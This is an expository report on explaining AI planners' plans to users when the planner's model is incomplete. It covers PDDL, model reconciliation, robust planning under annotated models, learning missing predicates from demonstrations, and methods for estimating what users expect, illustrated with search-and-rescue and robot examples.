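# Explaining AI plans to users when the planner's model is incomplete

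## What a planning model is and why a user may not accept its plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose, in advance, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The program that chooses the actions is called a planner, and it often runs on a robot. It works from a model, which is a written description of the present situation, the available actions and what each action does. The user, who has to accept the plan, judges it by their own picture of the task. Explaining plans is difficult because the user's picture seldom matches the planner's model, and because the model itself may be wrong.

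### States, actions and plans

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, a primer on the field, define a state as a set of propositions, which are simple statements such as "the dog is in the bedroom". They adopt the closed-world assumption, under which every proposition in the set is true and every other proposition is false. If the state does not contain the statement that the dog is dirty, the dog is clean. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can take place, and effects, which are the propositions it adds to the state and those it deletes. When all the preconditions of an action *a* appear in the state *s*, the next state is

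s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

and everything the action does not touch stays as it was.

For example, a robot may have to carry a block from place A to place B. At the start, both are at A and the robot's gripper is empty. The goal is a single proposition, that the block is at B, and three actions are enough for this task.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the block | robot at A, block at A, gripper empty | robot holds block | block at A, gripper empty |
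| Move from A to B | robot at A | robot at B | robot at A |
| Put down the block | robot at B, robot holds block | block at B, gripper empty | robot holds block |

The actions in this order end in a state that contains the goal, so the sequence is a plan. If the robot moves first, it leaves the block behind and can no longer pick it up. Each action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. If each action costs 1, this plan costs 3. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest possible cost. No shorter sequence gets the block to B, so this plan is optimal. By convention, a sequence that does not reach the goal has infinite cost.

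Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain model describes the actions in general terms, with variables where the table has A and B. The problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The move action comes out like this:

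```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?start ?end - place)
  :precondition (robot-in ?start)
  :effect       (and (not (robot-in ?start))
                     (robot-in ?end)))
```

The notation is still in use. *LOGIV* (2026), a system for long robot tasks, takes a PDDL domain and problem, searches for a plan, and passes the result to a separate program that checks the preconditions, the effects and the final goal. This check catches mistakes in the search, but it compares the plan only with the model. If a door is open in the model but jammed shut in reality, a plan that uses the door still passes.

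### The world, the planner's model and the user's model

This report distinguishes between the world, the planner's model and the user's model. The world is what actually happens when the robot acts. The planner's model is the initial state, goal and actions that the planner uses to compute a plan. The user's model is what the user believes about the task and about what the planner can do, and usually nobody has written it down.

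A plan can fail because the planner's model differs from the world. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot that delivers parts from a 3D printer to a human worker. A freshly printed part is hot and needs coolant before delivery, but the robot's model has no proposition for temperature. Hot and cool parts therefore produce the same state, the optimal plan under the model is to deliver every part immediately, and the worker may grab a hot one. If the worker then demonstrates the right procedure, the robot records only that the part becomes wet and is then delivered, so applying coolant seems unnecessary under its model.

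*UniDomain* (2025), a system that learns PDDL domains from recorded robot demonstrations, provides some evidence of where real models go wrong. Vision errors that produced a wrong initial state caused 53.4 percent of its planning failures, a domain model that lacked actions or propositions the task needed caused 33.3 percent, and a misreading of the goal caused 13.3 percent. Errors therefore occurred in all three parts of the planning model, which are the initial state, the set of actions and the goal. These percentages cover only one system and do not measure how often it failed.

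A good plan can also look wrong because the user's model differs from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. For the block-carrying task above, a person unfamiliar with the robot would expect roughly the three-step plan in the table. The robot's plan has four steps: pick up, tuck, move, put down. No shorter plan exists in the robot's model, but three steps are enough in the user's model, so the tucking looks pointless. If the user were allowed to remove that step, the robot could topple.

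Writing C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in M, the situation is

C(π, M_planner) = C*(M_planner), but C(π, M_user) > C*(M_user).

Here a single correction to the user's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, makes the four-step plan optimal in that model too. The smallest correction that achieves this is called a minimally complete explanation.

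The formula assumes that a person with the planner's model and reasoning ability would need no explanation of an optimal plan, but would want one for any worse plan. This assumption is convenient but not obviously true. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which covers systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, calls the need for optimal plans generally questionable. It also points out that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. A commander who is short of time, for example, may well be content with a route that works, even if it isn't optimal.

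Both mismatches can occur at once and interact. Suppose a robot plans a detour because it has found rubble in a corridor that the user's map shows as clear. The detour goes through a door that is jammed, which the user knows from a camera but the robot does not know. The user objects to the detour because of the outdated map. When the robot explains the rubble, the user drops the objection, and unless the user connects the door with the new route, the team proceeds with a plan that will fail. The user's acceptance is therefore not evidence that the plan works. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati concede in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that the robot's model may be wrong and that the robot can explain only from the model it has.

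### Known and unknown gaps

Dietterich (2017) argues in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model, so a planner's model cannot be completed before its plans need explaining. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs to have no potato in the tail pipe, and nobody can list every condition of that sort. Researchers call this the qualification problem. The related ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. Dietterich adds that a model of everything would be undesirable, because a system needs more data to learn a more complex model accurately.

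A planning model may or may not represent its own gaps. Dietterich uses "known unknowns" for uncertain matters that a computer can reason about explicitly, and "unknown unknowns" for matters that its models do not capture at all. If a robot's model includes a door marked as possibly locked, the gap is known, and the planner can route around the door or schedule an action to inspect it. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) handles known gaps by listing each action's possible preconditions and effects alongside its definite ones. A model with these additions is an annotated model.

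The gap in the printer robot's model is unknown to the robot. The model has no entry for temperature, so the planner cannot represent uncertainty about it. Sharma and colleagues note that the standard methods for planning with partial observations do not help, because they still require a full description of the possible states. The robot can detect such a gap only indirectly, when something happens that its model cannot explain, such as a competent teacher taking two steps where the model calls for one. If the teacher's plan is valid in the robot's model and has the same cost as the robot's own plan, it does not reveal the gap.

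What a planning model can represent depends a good deal on the vocabulary its designers supply. When the robot in *EvoPlan* (2026) finds no way along a route, the system adds the fact "route blocked" to its PDDL problem and plans again, which it can do because the designers provided a proposition for blocked routes. The published runs used one other fact of this kind, which states that there is no safe way to approach a person. To represent a slippery floor, the designers would have had to add a third proposition.

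Users also have gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) observes that a person may not realize that an object or an action is missing from the robot's model, and so cannot be expected to mention it. The planner's estimate of the user's model can also be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish two reasons a user might ask "why not a different plan?": the user may be mistaken about the robot, which the robot can correct, or the robot may be mistaken about the user. In the second case, the first sign of the error is likely to be an explanation that doesn't satisfy the user.

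### Semi-autonomous teams and the search-and-rescue scenario

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate on its own under some conditions but may need human intervention to achieve its goals. A person may observe the situation better, do some things more competently, or do things the machine cannot, such as climb stairs. Many existing machines plan as if no such person existed. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's model may not include its owner carrying it to another floor, although this is the one action that would let it finish the job.

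A semi-autonomous team consists of such a system and a person who delegates goals to it. The system makes its own plans, and the person keeps the right to question or override them. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) observe that robots that plan toward goals typically treat their initial model as complete. They argue that a robot teammate also needs a model of what people expect of it.

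The usual test case is urban search and rescue. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up to the 2017 paper, describes a robot inside a building after a disaster and a human commander directing the operation from outside. The commander has a map from before the disaster, but rubble has since closed some passages and collapsed walls have opened others. The commander gives the robot high-level tasks and leaves the route to the robot, which may have the better view of the building. The robot does not report every change it finds, because the commander has other work and too many reports would be a burden. As a result, the commander sometimes sees the robot turn away from what the map shows as the short route and wants to know why. In these experiments the two models differ only in the map, which in planning terms is a difference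 in the initial state. The method for generating explanations treats differences in goals or abilities the same way.

The setting comes from Bartlett's (2015) master's thesis, *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*. Twenty pairs of people searched a virtual building in the video game Minecraft for fifteen minutes. One partner, the searcher, played the robot inside, while the other worked outside with a map that did not match the building's walls and doorways. In half of the pairs the searcher could act only on explicit instructions, while in the other half the searcher planned the search and acted independently. The pairs with independent searchers averaged 22.6 of 38 possible points, compared with 17.5 for the other pairs, and used about half as many words (roughly 890 against 1,770). Across all pairs, those that devoted a larger share of their talk to mismatches between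 the map and the building tended to score higher (r = 0.64).

The reduction in words is better supported than the difference in scores. The difference in scores was significant in an analysis that adjusted for five other measures, but the sample was small. The searcher also had a copy of the map only in the independent condition, so the conditions differed in more than autonomy. The correlation is suggestive evidence about explanation, but good teams may simply have noticed more mismatches to talk about.

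In this setting, the commander sometimes knows something the robot does not. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a simulated rescue of this kind. One minute into a 20-minute search, the experimenters told the human partner which doors were blocked, while the planning robot could find out only by pushing a door and failing to open it. The human partner also had to solve spatial puzzles, which stood in for a commander's other duties. After each action, the robot waited ten seconds for an instruction and then carried on with its own plan, which left the human partner little time to ask for a reason and even less to dispute it.

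### Explanation as soliloquy

Planning systems produced explanations long before anyone modeled the user. This work grew out of earlier expert systems and mostly aimed to show that a plan was correct, or good, according to the planner's own model. For example, *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that represents a plan as formulas of first-order logic and constructs each explanation as a proof, so the explanation is provably correct with respect to the planning system that produced the plan. According to Ulm University's web page *PANDA Explanation*, the resulting software answers questions such as "Why do I have to execute this action at all?" and translates the proof into English or German.

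Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) call this kind of explanation a soliloquy. The planner explains its plan in terms of its own model, and the designers assume that this also helps the listener. The researchers accept that this assumption may hold for an expert who is debugging the system and knows how it works internally, but they argue that it is completely unrealistic for most other people, because their model of the task may differ significantly from the planner's.

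The criticism applies more strongly to some questions than to others. If a user asks why the Fetch robot tucks its arm, a proof from the robot's model will include the fact that moving requires a tucked arm, which is what the user didn't know. But if the commander outside the damaged building asks why the robot does not take the south corridor, a proof that every step of the northern route serves the goal will contain only statements the commander never doubted. The proof will omit the rubble in the south corridor because the rubble is not a precondition of anything in the plan. To answer the commander, the planner has to represent the commander's belief that the corridor is clear.

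Chakraborti and colleagues instead propose model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing the user's model until the plan makes sense in it. Unlike a soliloquy, this requires a description of what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the planner already has this description, written in PDDL like its own model, and that the user can work out optimal plans as well as the planner can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* rejects the first assumption as unrealistic, at least for assistive robots, because spelling out an entire mental model is too much work to expect of a user.

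## Recording what the planner does not know about its task

An explanation by model reconciliation is only as good as the planner's model. Designers often cannot complete that model, but they can often say where it is likely to be incomplete. For example, a designer may suspect that a fault in a robot's gripper prevents it from lifting heavy balls, but have no way to check before the robot tries. If the model records this suspicion, the planner can plan around the possible fault, and the robot can later give it as a reason for the plan.

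### Annotated models and plan robustness

*Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002) presents an early method of this kind, in which designers state which parts of a model are complete. A designer can declare that an action does not rely on a certain condition, or does not make it true or false. Anything the designer has not ruled out remains possible. A program then lists each plan's "risks", the points where a missing precondition or effect could make it fail, and prefers plans with fewer of them. In a test on randomly generated problems, 76.7 percent of all candidate plans reached the goal, compared with 87.6 percent of the tenth of those plans with the fewest risks. However, the number of risks does not measure a plan's probability of failure, because a likely omission and an unlikely one of the same type count equally.

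*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* replaces the count with a probability. In its annotated model, each possible precondition or effect has a weight between 0 and 1, the designer's estimate of the chance that it is real. If the designer gives no estimate, the weight is 1/2. The model treats any proposition the designer has not listed for an action as irrelevant to that action.

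Deciding for every possible precondition and effect whether it is real produces one fully specified model, called a completion. With K such possible conditions there are 2^K completions, so ten conditions already give 1,024. The method assumes that the conditions are independent. The probability of a completion is therefore a product, with a factor *w* for each condition that is real in it and 1 − *w* for each one that is not. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

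R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completions Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

The planner is uncertain about a fixed fact, namely whether the gripper has the fault. If it does, the gripper will fail on every heavy ball, so a plan becomes more robust only if it does something different, such as using another robot. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* contrasts this with actions whose effects depend on chance, where trying again raises the odds of success.

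The definition also needs a rule for actions whose preconditions are unmet. Under the rule the researchers call generous execution, such an action leaves the state unchanged and the robot goes on to the next action. In ordinary planning, the rest of the plan would be undefined, so a backup action could never help because the plan would have failed before the robot reached it. Generous execution is reasonable when a weak gripper tries to lift a heavy ball, since the ball stays on the floor. It is a poor fit when a robot stacks a heavy item on a glass one, since the glass could break.

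### A constructed example: clearing rubble

In a constructed example with invented probabilities, a robot in a damaged building is holding a tool and knows its position. It plans to clear rubble from a doorway, move into the next room and survey it. The goal is a completed survey, and each action depends on the one before it. The designer is unsure whether clearing needs a free hand (probability 0.5), whether moving makes the robot lose its position fix (0.2), and whether surveying needs that fix (0.5). These three unknowns give eight completions.

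| Clearing needs a free hand | Moving loses the fix | Surveying needs the fix | Probability | Clear, move, survey | Same plan, tool stowed first | Tool stowed and fix restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.05 | fails | fails | works |
| yes | yes | no | 0.05 | fails | works | works |
| yes | no | yes | 0.20 | fails | works | works |
| yes | no | no | 0.20 | fails | works | works |
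| no | yes | yes | 0.05 | fails | fails | works |
| no | yes | no | 0.05 | works | works | works |
| no | no | yes | 0.20 | works | works | works |
| no | no | no | 0.20 | works | works | works |
| | | | Robustness | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1 |

The three-step plan fails if clearing needs a free hand, or if moving loses the position fix and surveying needs it. Its robustness is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45. Suppose the robot can also stow the tool and restore its position fix, and both actions are certain to work. Stowing the tool before clearing raises the robustness to 0.90, and also restoring the fix after moving raises it to 1.

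A robustness of 1 means that the plan works in all eight completions. It could still fail if the floor gives way, because none of the possible conditions concerns the floor. Within the model, though, the five-step plan's success no longer depends on the designer's guesses. If the designer raised the first probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the three-step plan's robustness would fall to 0.09, but the five-step plan's would stay at 1.

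### Finding a robust plan

The researchers find robust plans by translating the task into conformant probabilistic planning, an existing type of problem in which the initial state is uncertain. The planner must find one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without any observations along the way.

The translation turns doubts about actions into doubts about the initial state. For each possible condition it adds a hidden proposition, which is either true or false from the start and never changes. The action then has a separate conditional effect for each case. In the rubble example, the translated clearing action looks like this:

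```
(:action clear
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and
    (when (and (robot-at-rubble) (clearing-needs-free-hand)
               (hand-free))
          (doorway-clear))
    (when (and (robot-at-rubble) (not (clearing-needs-free-hand)))
          (doorway-clear))))
```

The hidden proposition "clearing needs a free hand" is true at the start with probability 0.5. The translated clearing action has no preconditions, so the robot can always attempt it, and if none of the action's conditional effects applies, nothing changes. An action with *n* possible conditions gets 2^n conditional effects. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* proves that a plan's robustness is at least ρ exactly when its translated version reaches the goal with probability at least ρ. The planner can find the most robust plan by repeating the search with a higher threshold each time. The annotations cover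 only actions, but the translated problem could also include uncertainty about the initial state, such as whether a door is locked, because it already starts from a probability distribution over states.

The main difficulty is computation, because calculating a plan's robustness exactly is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The researchers tested the translation with the Probabilistic-FF planner, partly on a delivery task in which robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots had a 0.7 chance of being unable to lift the containers, so using robots from *k* manufacturers gives a robustness of 1 − 0.7^k. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan for a robustness threshold of 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan for a threshold of 0.4.

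The formula gives 0.51 for robots from two manufacturers, which is enough for the 0.4 threshold, but the plan for that threshold used all five. The researchers attribute the surplus to a simplification in Probabilistic-FF. Some of the extra steps in a robust plan can therefore be unnecessary, and a user who objects to them may be right.

Later work by Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, avoids the exact calculation by guiding the search with upper and lower bounds on robustness. In most of the tested domains, their planner, PISA, outperformed a state-of-the-art planner for incomplete models in both plan quality and speed.

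### DeFault and Goalie

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents a planner called DeFault, which keeps track of why a plan might fail. It uses the same lists of possible preconditions and effects but gives them no weights. It also has a stricter rule for failure: the whole plan fails as soon as one action fails. The stricter rule makes no difference to the three-step rubble plan, because every step is necessary. It matters if the robot first tries to clear the rubble with the tool in its hand, then stows the tool and tries again. If the second attempt does no harm, the robustness of this plan is 0.90 under generous execution and 0.45 under the strict rule.

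DeFault labels each action and proposition with a logical formula that describes the completions in which it fails. In the rubble example, the label on clearing is "clearing needs a free hand". Moving inherits this label, because a failed clearing ruins everything after it. Surveying adds the combination that involves the position fix, so the label for the whole plan is:

(clearing needs a free hand) or (moving loses the fix and surveying needs the fix)

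Weber and Bryce call such a formula a failure explanation. This one is true in five of the eight completions. Stowing the tool removes the part before "or", and restoring the fix removes the part after it.

Counting the completions that satisfy a long formula is slow, so DeFault can instead count prime implicants, the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough to make the plan fail. The two prime implicants of the formula above are the need for a free hand and the pair of conditions about the position fix. DeFault compares plans first by how many single conditions can cause failure, since a single condition usually holds in more completions than a combination.

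The tests covered four planning domains, with up to ten thousand possible conditions in a problem. In 629 cases, a version of DeFault that tracked only single-condition failures found a better plan than a version that ignored the gaps, and in 155 cases it found a worse one. However, it solved only 1,075 problems, while the version that ignored the gaps solved 1,751. Weber and Bryce also translated the problems for POND, a conformant probabilistic planner, which solved 232. This is evidence that the translation was impractical, at least with the planners of the time.

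Learning happens in a separate program called Goalie, which carries out DeFault's plans and can observe the complete state after every action. If the robot clears the rubble while still holding the tool, Goalie removes from the model the possible precondition that clearing needs a free hand. If an action changes nothing, Goalie records that either one of the action's unmet possible preconditions is real or the action succeeded without a visible effect. It makes a new plan when the next action is certain to fail, or when it can infer that an earlier one failed.

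On longer problems, Goalie needed fewer actions and fewer new plans when DeFault took the gaps into account. But among the runs that lasted more than ten seconds, ignoring the gaps was sometimes up to ten times faster overall, because planning took less time.

Learning also affects explanations, because the robot may resolve a doubt that justified a step at the first doorway before it reaches the second. Once the robot has cleared rubble with the tool in its hand, it can no longer give "clearing may need a free hand" as a reason for stowing the tool.

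### Explaining a step that rests on a doubt

Suppose the commander is sure that the robot can clear rubble with one hand and keep track of its position as it moves. In the commander's model three steps are enough, so the robot's five-step plan looks wasteful. Model reconciliation would require a fact missing from the commander's model, but the robot has none to offer. If it told the commander that clearing needs a free hand, it would be asserting something that has a probability of only 0.5 in its own model. The case for restoring the position fix is weaker still, because the combination of conditions that makes this step necessary has a probability of only 0.1.

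The robot can explain that it stows the tool because it does not know whether it can clear rubble while holding it, and that this one step raises the chance of success from 45 to 90 percent. It can measure how much each step matters by recalculating the plan's robustness without that step. The robustness of the five-step plan falls from 1 to 0.5 without stowing the tool, and to 0.9 without restoring the fix.

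Expressing a doubt also encourages the commander to resolve it. If the commander has watched this robot clear rubble with a tool in its hand, the commander can say so. The planner can then set the probability to zero and drop the step, which is a simple case of the user correcting the planner. If the robot had presented the doubt as a fact, the commander would have been less likely to offer this information and might have deferred to the robot despite knowing better.

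The two may also agree on every probability and still disagree about the plan. Restoring the fix takes one step and adds ten percentage points, and a commander short of time may reasonably prefer to skip it. Nothing in either model settles this. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* leaves the choice to whoever sets the robustness threshold or the plan's cost limit, so a full explanation of a robust plan would also have to mention that choice.

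A weight of 0.5 may be a considered estimate or the default for a condition that nobody has assessed. If the robot reports even odds in the second case, it gives the commander a precise figure that is not based on any assessment. The robot would be more accurate if it said that the designers did not know the odds.

Few methods seem to exist for explaining robust plans to users, and most of the related work has another purpose. Garland and Lesh describe their framework as a way to justify an agent's behavior when no plan is provably correct. They discuss "extra" steps that re-establish a condition in case an earlier action has undone it, as restoring the position fix does. But they use the risks to choose between plans, and their experiments involve no users. DeFault uses its failure explanations to guide its search, and Goalie determines whether an action can or will fail by checking them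 against what it has learned. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies annotated models to uncertainty about the user's beliefs, which is a separate problem.

People often mention doubts when they pass on plans. *Planning for Contingencies*, which presents a planner called Cassandra, gives the example "try taking Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland". The doubt is part of this plan because the driver will find out whether the road is blocked and choose a route accordingly. The rubble plan has no such branch. The robot stows the tool in every case, so the commander sees the precaution but not the doubt that prompted it. Translating DeFault's formula into an English sentence would probably be easy, but it would not show whether users find a doubt convincing.

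### Gaps the planner is unaware of

Annotations cover only the gaps that a designer thought of. Domain concretization, which Sharma and colleagues developed for problems like the printer robot's, uses demonstrations by users to look for others. Their main example is a robot that packs items into boxes. Fragile items break if another item is stacked on them, but the robot's model has no proposition for fragility. For two items, one of them fragile, the robot's plan takes five actions and stacks both in one box. A teacher who knows about fragility opens a second box, for a total of six actions. The method assumes that teachers always demonstrate an optimal plan, so the extra action reveals a gap in the model, as it did with the printer robot.

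The robot then searches for changes to its model that would make the demonstration optimal. It invents a new predicate with a placeholder name such as "pred_1" and tries adding it to the preconditions and effects of various actions, and to the initial state. It tries the smallest changes first. A changed model becomes a candidate if every demonstration passes three tests in it:

1. The demonstration reaches the goal.
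2. Leaving out any single action would prevent it from reaching the goal.
3. No cheaper plan exists.

The second test is logically redundant, because a plan with an unnecessary action cannot be optimal. It is there because it is much quicker to check than the third.

Usually several candidates remain. After one demonstration, the robot may not be able to tell whether all items are fragile or only the yellow ones. For a new task, it therefore looks for a plan that is likely to work across the candidates, again by translating the problem into conformant probabilistic planning. The candidates take the place of the completions in an annotated model, but their probabilities come from the search rather than from a designer. If the robot does not know which items in a new task have the invented property, it treats all the possibilities as equally likely.

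Sharma and colleagues tested the method by deleting up to three predicates from two standard planning domains, one about planetary rovers and one about mining gold. The version that processes demonstrations one at a time produced successful plans for all 134 test problems. The unrepaired models produced no successful plans. The successful plans were on average at most 1.25 actions longer than those from the complete model. A faster version, which explored a random fifth of the options at each point, succeeded on only 121 problems because its candidates did not always include the complete model.

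Sharma and colleagues explain in a longer version of the paper that they supplied enough demonstrations for every test plan to succeed, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Two to six demonstrations were usually enough, which is a more informative result. A planner with the complete model, rather than a person, generated all the demonstrations, so they were guaranteed to be optimal. The deleted predicates were never true in the initial state, so these tests did not cover properties like fragility, which an item has from the start. Search time also grew quickly, reaching about seven hours when three predicates were missing from the rover domain.

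A simulated packing robot had to learn about fragility from demonstrations. Before them, it dropped a fragile item into a box and stacked another item on top. Afterwards, it packed the sturdy item first and then placed the fragile one carefully on top. This shows that the method can handle such a property, but it is a single illustration with no success rate.

Human demonstrations would probably include more unnecessary steps than a planner's. Suppose a person demonstrating the rubble task is unsure whether the tool must be stowed and stows it just in case. The method assumes that every action in a demonstration is necessary, so the robot would invent a condition that makes stowing necessary. Its model would hold that condition as fact, with no record of the teacher's doubt, and the robot might later present it to another user as the reason for the step.

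Even a correct candidate model is hard to use in explanations if the planner has no words for the properties in it. The packing robot may learn that it can stack an item only on items that have the property "pred_1", and plan accordingly, without having a word for fragility. If a user asks why it opened a second box, the accurate answer based on its model is that the item in the first box lacks pred_1. The user then has to work out what pred_1 means from the items that have it, unless the robot points to the demonstration from which it inferred the rule or asks the teacher to name the property.

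## Estimating what the user expects

In the search-and-rescue experiments, the designers knew what the commander believed because the commander's model was the old map. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that users' models are harder to obtain for task planning in general, so a planner has to learn them.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that observing how users work reveals only how they model themselves, while an explanation depends on what they believe about the robot. A commander who climbs over low rubble shows that people can climb it, but not whether the commander expects the robot to do the same. Users' behavior would show what they expect of the robot only if they assumed it was just like them.

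Researchers have tried three main ways to estimate the user's model. These differ in how much they require from the user and in what they provide to the planner.

| Method | What the user provides | What the planner obtains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on plan steps | Judgments about the steps of many plans | A prediction of how much of a new plan will make sense | It does not identify the belief behind an objection |
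| Lattice of simplified models | One or more alternative plans | Facts that the user must be missing | It has no place for a user who knows more than the planner |
| Argument dialogue | Arguments and confidence ratings over several rounds | A probability for each possible set of beliefs | It covers only the facts that designers listed in advance |

### Learning from labels on plan steps

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assume that people make sense of a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks. In their example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations, and an observer labels each action "collect", "store" or "observe". The rover drives to a resource and loads it, which the observer labels "collect". The observer now expects it to drive to the storage area. Instead it heads toward one of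 the locations to be observed, which is surprising but still fits "observe". Then it turns around and drives back before reaching that location. The observer can find no task for this action and leaves it without a label. The plan's explicability is

number of actions with at least one label ÷ number of actions,

so a ten-step plan with two unlabeled steps scores 0.8. From a set of labeled plans, the researchers train a conditional random field, a statistical model for sequences, to predict the labels that people would give to a new plan.

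The researchers tested the method with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier than others but looked the same. The plan that took the least effort could therefore include extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy block, which made no sense to an observer. Thirteen people labeled plans for eight problems. The plans chosen with the learned labels had an average explicability of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for the least-effort plans, and people also rated them as easier to understand (9.65 against 6.92 out of 10). The researchers had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary problems.

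The labels predict whether people will accept a plan, but they do not show what people believe. When observers left a step unlabeled, the robot could not infer that they thought all the blocks weighed the same, so it could choose a different plan but not work out that it should tell them which block was heavy. If someone did tell them, they would probably label the same steps differently, and the training data would be out of date.

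*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak and Zhang, 2019) applied the method to a simulated rescue. The person chose which location the robot should visit next, using a map that did not show some of the obstacles. After each robot action during training, the system asked whether the action made sense. Trained on 34 recorded runs, the method produced plans in which 82.0 percent of the actions were explicable, compared with 67.2 percent for an ordinary planner. These figures come from only four test problems, and the planners tied on two of them. In plans made with real people, the figure was 81.1 percent, so people also find some of the robot's actions puzzling when they direct it themselves.

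If the commander answers "no" when the robot turns away from the south corridor, the commander may believe that the corridor is clear, want the robot to search a nearer room first, or know of a danger on the new route. The label "no" doesn't distinguish these cases, and telling the commander about the rubble helps only in the first.

A questionnaire can fill part of this gap. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave, such as whether it should signal before changing lanes. They turned the majority answers into a PDDL model of what drivers expect. The drivers also labeled the steps of 40 simulated plans. The researchers used regression to relate each plan's explicability to its distance from the plans that the PDDL model predicted. They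 measured distance by differences in actions, states and the links between one action's effects and the next action's preconditions. The regression explained 90 percent of the variation in explicability for the car and 75 percent for a delivery robot, for which the designers wrote the user's model themselves.

This method produces an explicit model of the user, which a planner could in principle use for model reconciliation. However, the model describes the majority view among drivers rather than any one person's view. The researchers left out two questions on which the drivers split almost evenly. On the other six, between 75 and 100 percent of the drivers gave the majority answer. If the answers were independent, only about a third of the drivers would agree with the majority on all six. An explanation based on this model could therefore correct a mistaken belief that the passenger does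 not hold, or fail to correct one that the passenger does hold.

### Locating the user in a lattice of simplified models

A planner can learn something about an individual from a single question if it makes a stronger assumption. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) assumes that the user's model is a simplified version of the planner's. A novice's model lacks more of the planner's propositions than an expert's does. The possible user models form a lattice with the planner's full model at the bottom, and each step up removes one proposition.

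*Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) contains the fullest version of the method. To remove a proposition, the planner deletes it from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. This only removes requirements, so any plan that works in the full model also works in every simplified one. A plan that works in a simplified model may fail in the full one, which is why a novice may propose a plan that cannot work.

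Their main example is a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample at a location called w1. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 percent, which the rover does not have at the start. Its plan has four steps:

1. Drive from w0 to the lander.
2. Recharge at the lander.
3. Drive from the lander to w1.
4. Sample the rock.

The operator asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to w1 and take the sample. Researchers call this alternative plan a foil. The designers have listed five propositions that an operator might not know about: three battery thresholds, whether the rover's storage is full and whether its solar panels are active.

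The planner checks which models in the lattice would allow the foil to work. The foil fails in every model that includes the 75 percent threshold, because the rover would arrive at w1 with too little charge. The operator evidently expects it to work, so the operator's model must lack that threshold. Seven models fit the foil, and the planner does not need to identify which one is the operator's. It needs to check its explanation against only the two most simplified of them, because an explanation that refutes the foil in those two also refutes it in the others. The explanation is that sampling requires a charge above 75 percent, that the rover has less than this, and that recharging at the lander solves the problem. It does not need to mention storage or solar panels.

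An engineer might propose a different foil: drive to w1, charge the battery from the solar cells, then take the sample. The planner would then explain that this plan fails because the solar panels are not active.

The two foils lead to suitable explanations, but the planner learns less about the users from them than it could. The charging step in the engineer's foil would be pointless to someone who had never heard of the battery limits, so it suggests that the engineer knows about them. The planner misses this clue because it checks only whether the foil works, and the engineer's foil also works in models without battery limits. A foil can therefore show the planner that a user lacks a fact, but not that the user knows one, so the planner in effect treats every user as the least informed person who could have proposed that plan.

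This does not make the explanation longer than necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the shortest explanation for the most simplified candidates is also the shortest for the actual user, provided that the user's model is in the lattice. They measure length by the number of changes an explanation makes to the user's model.

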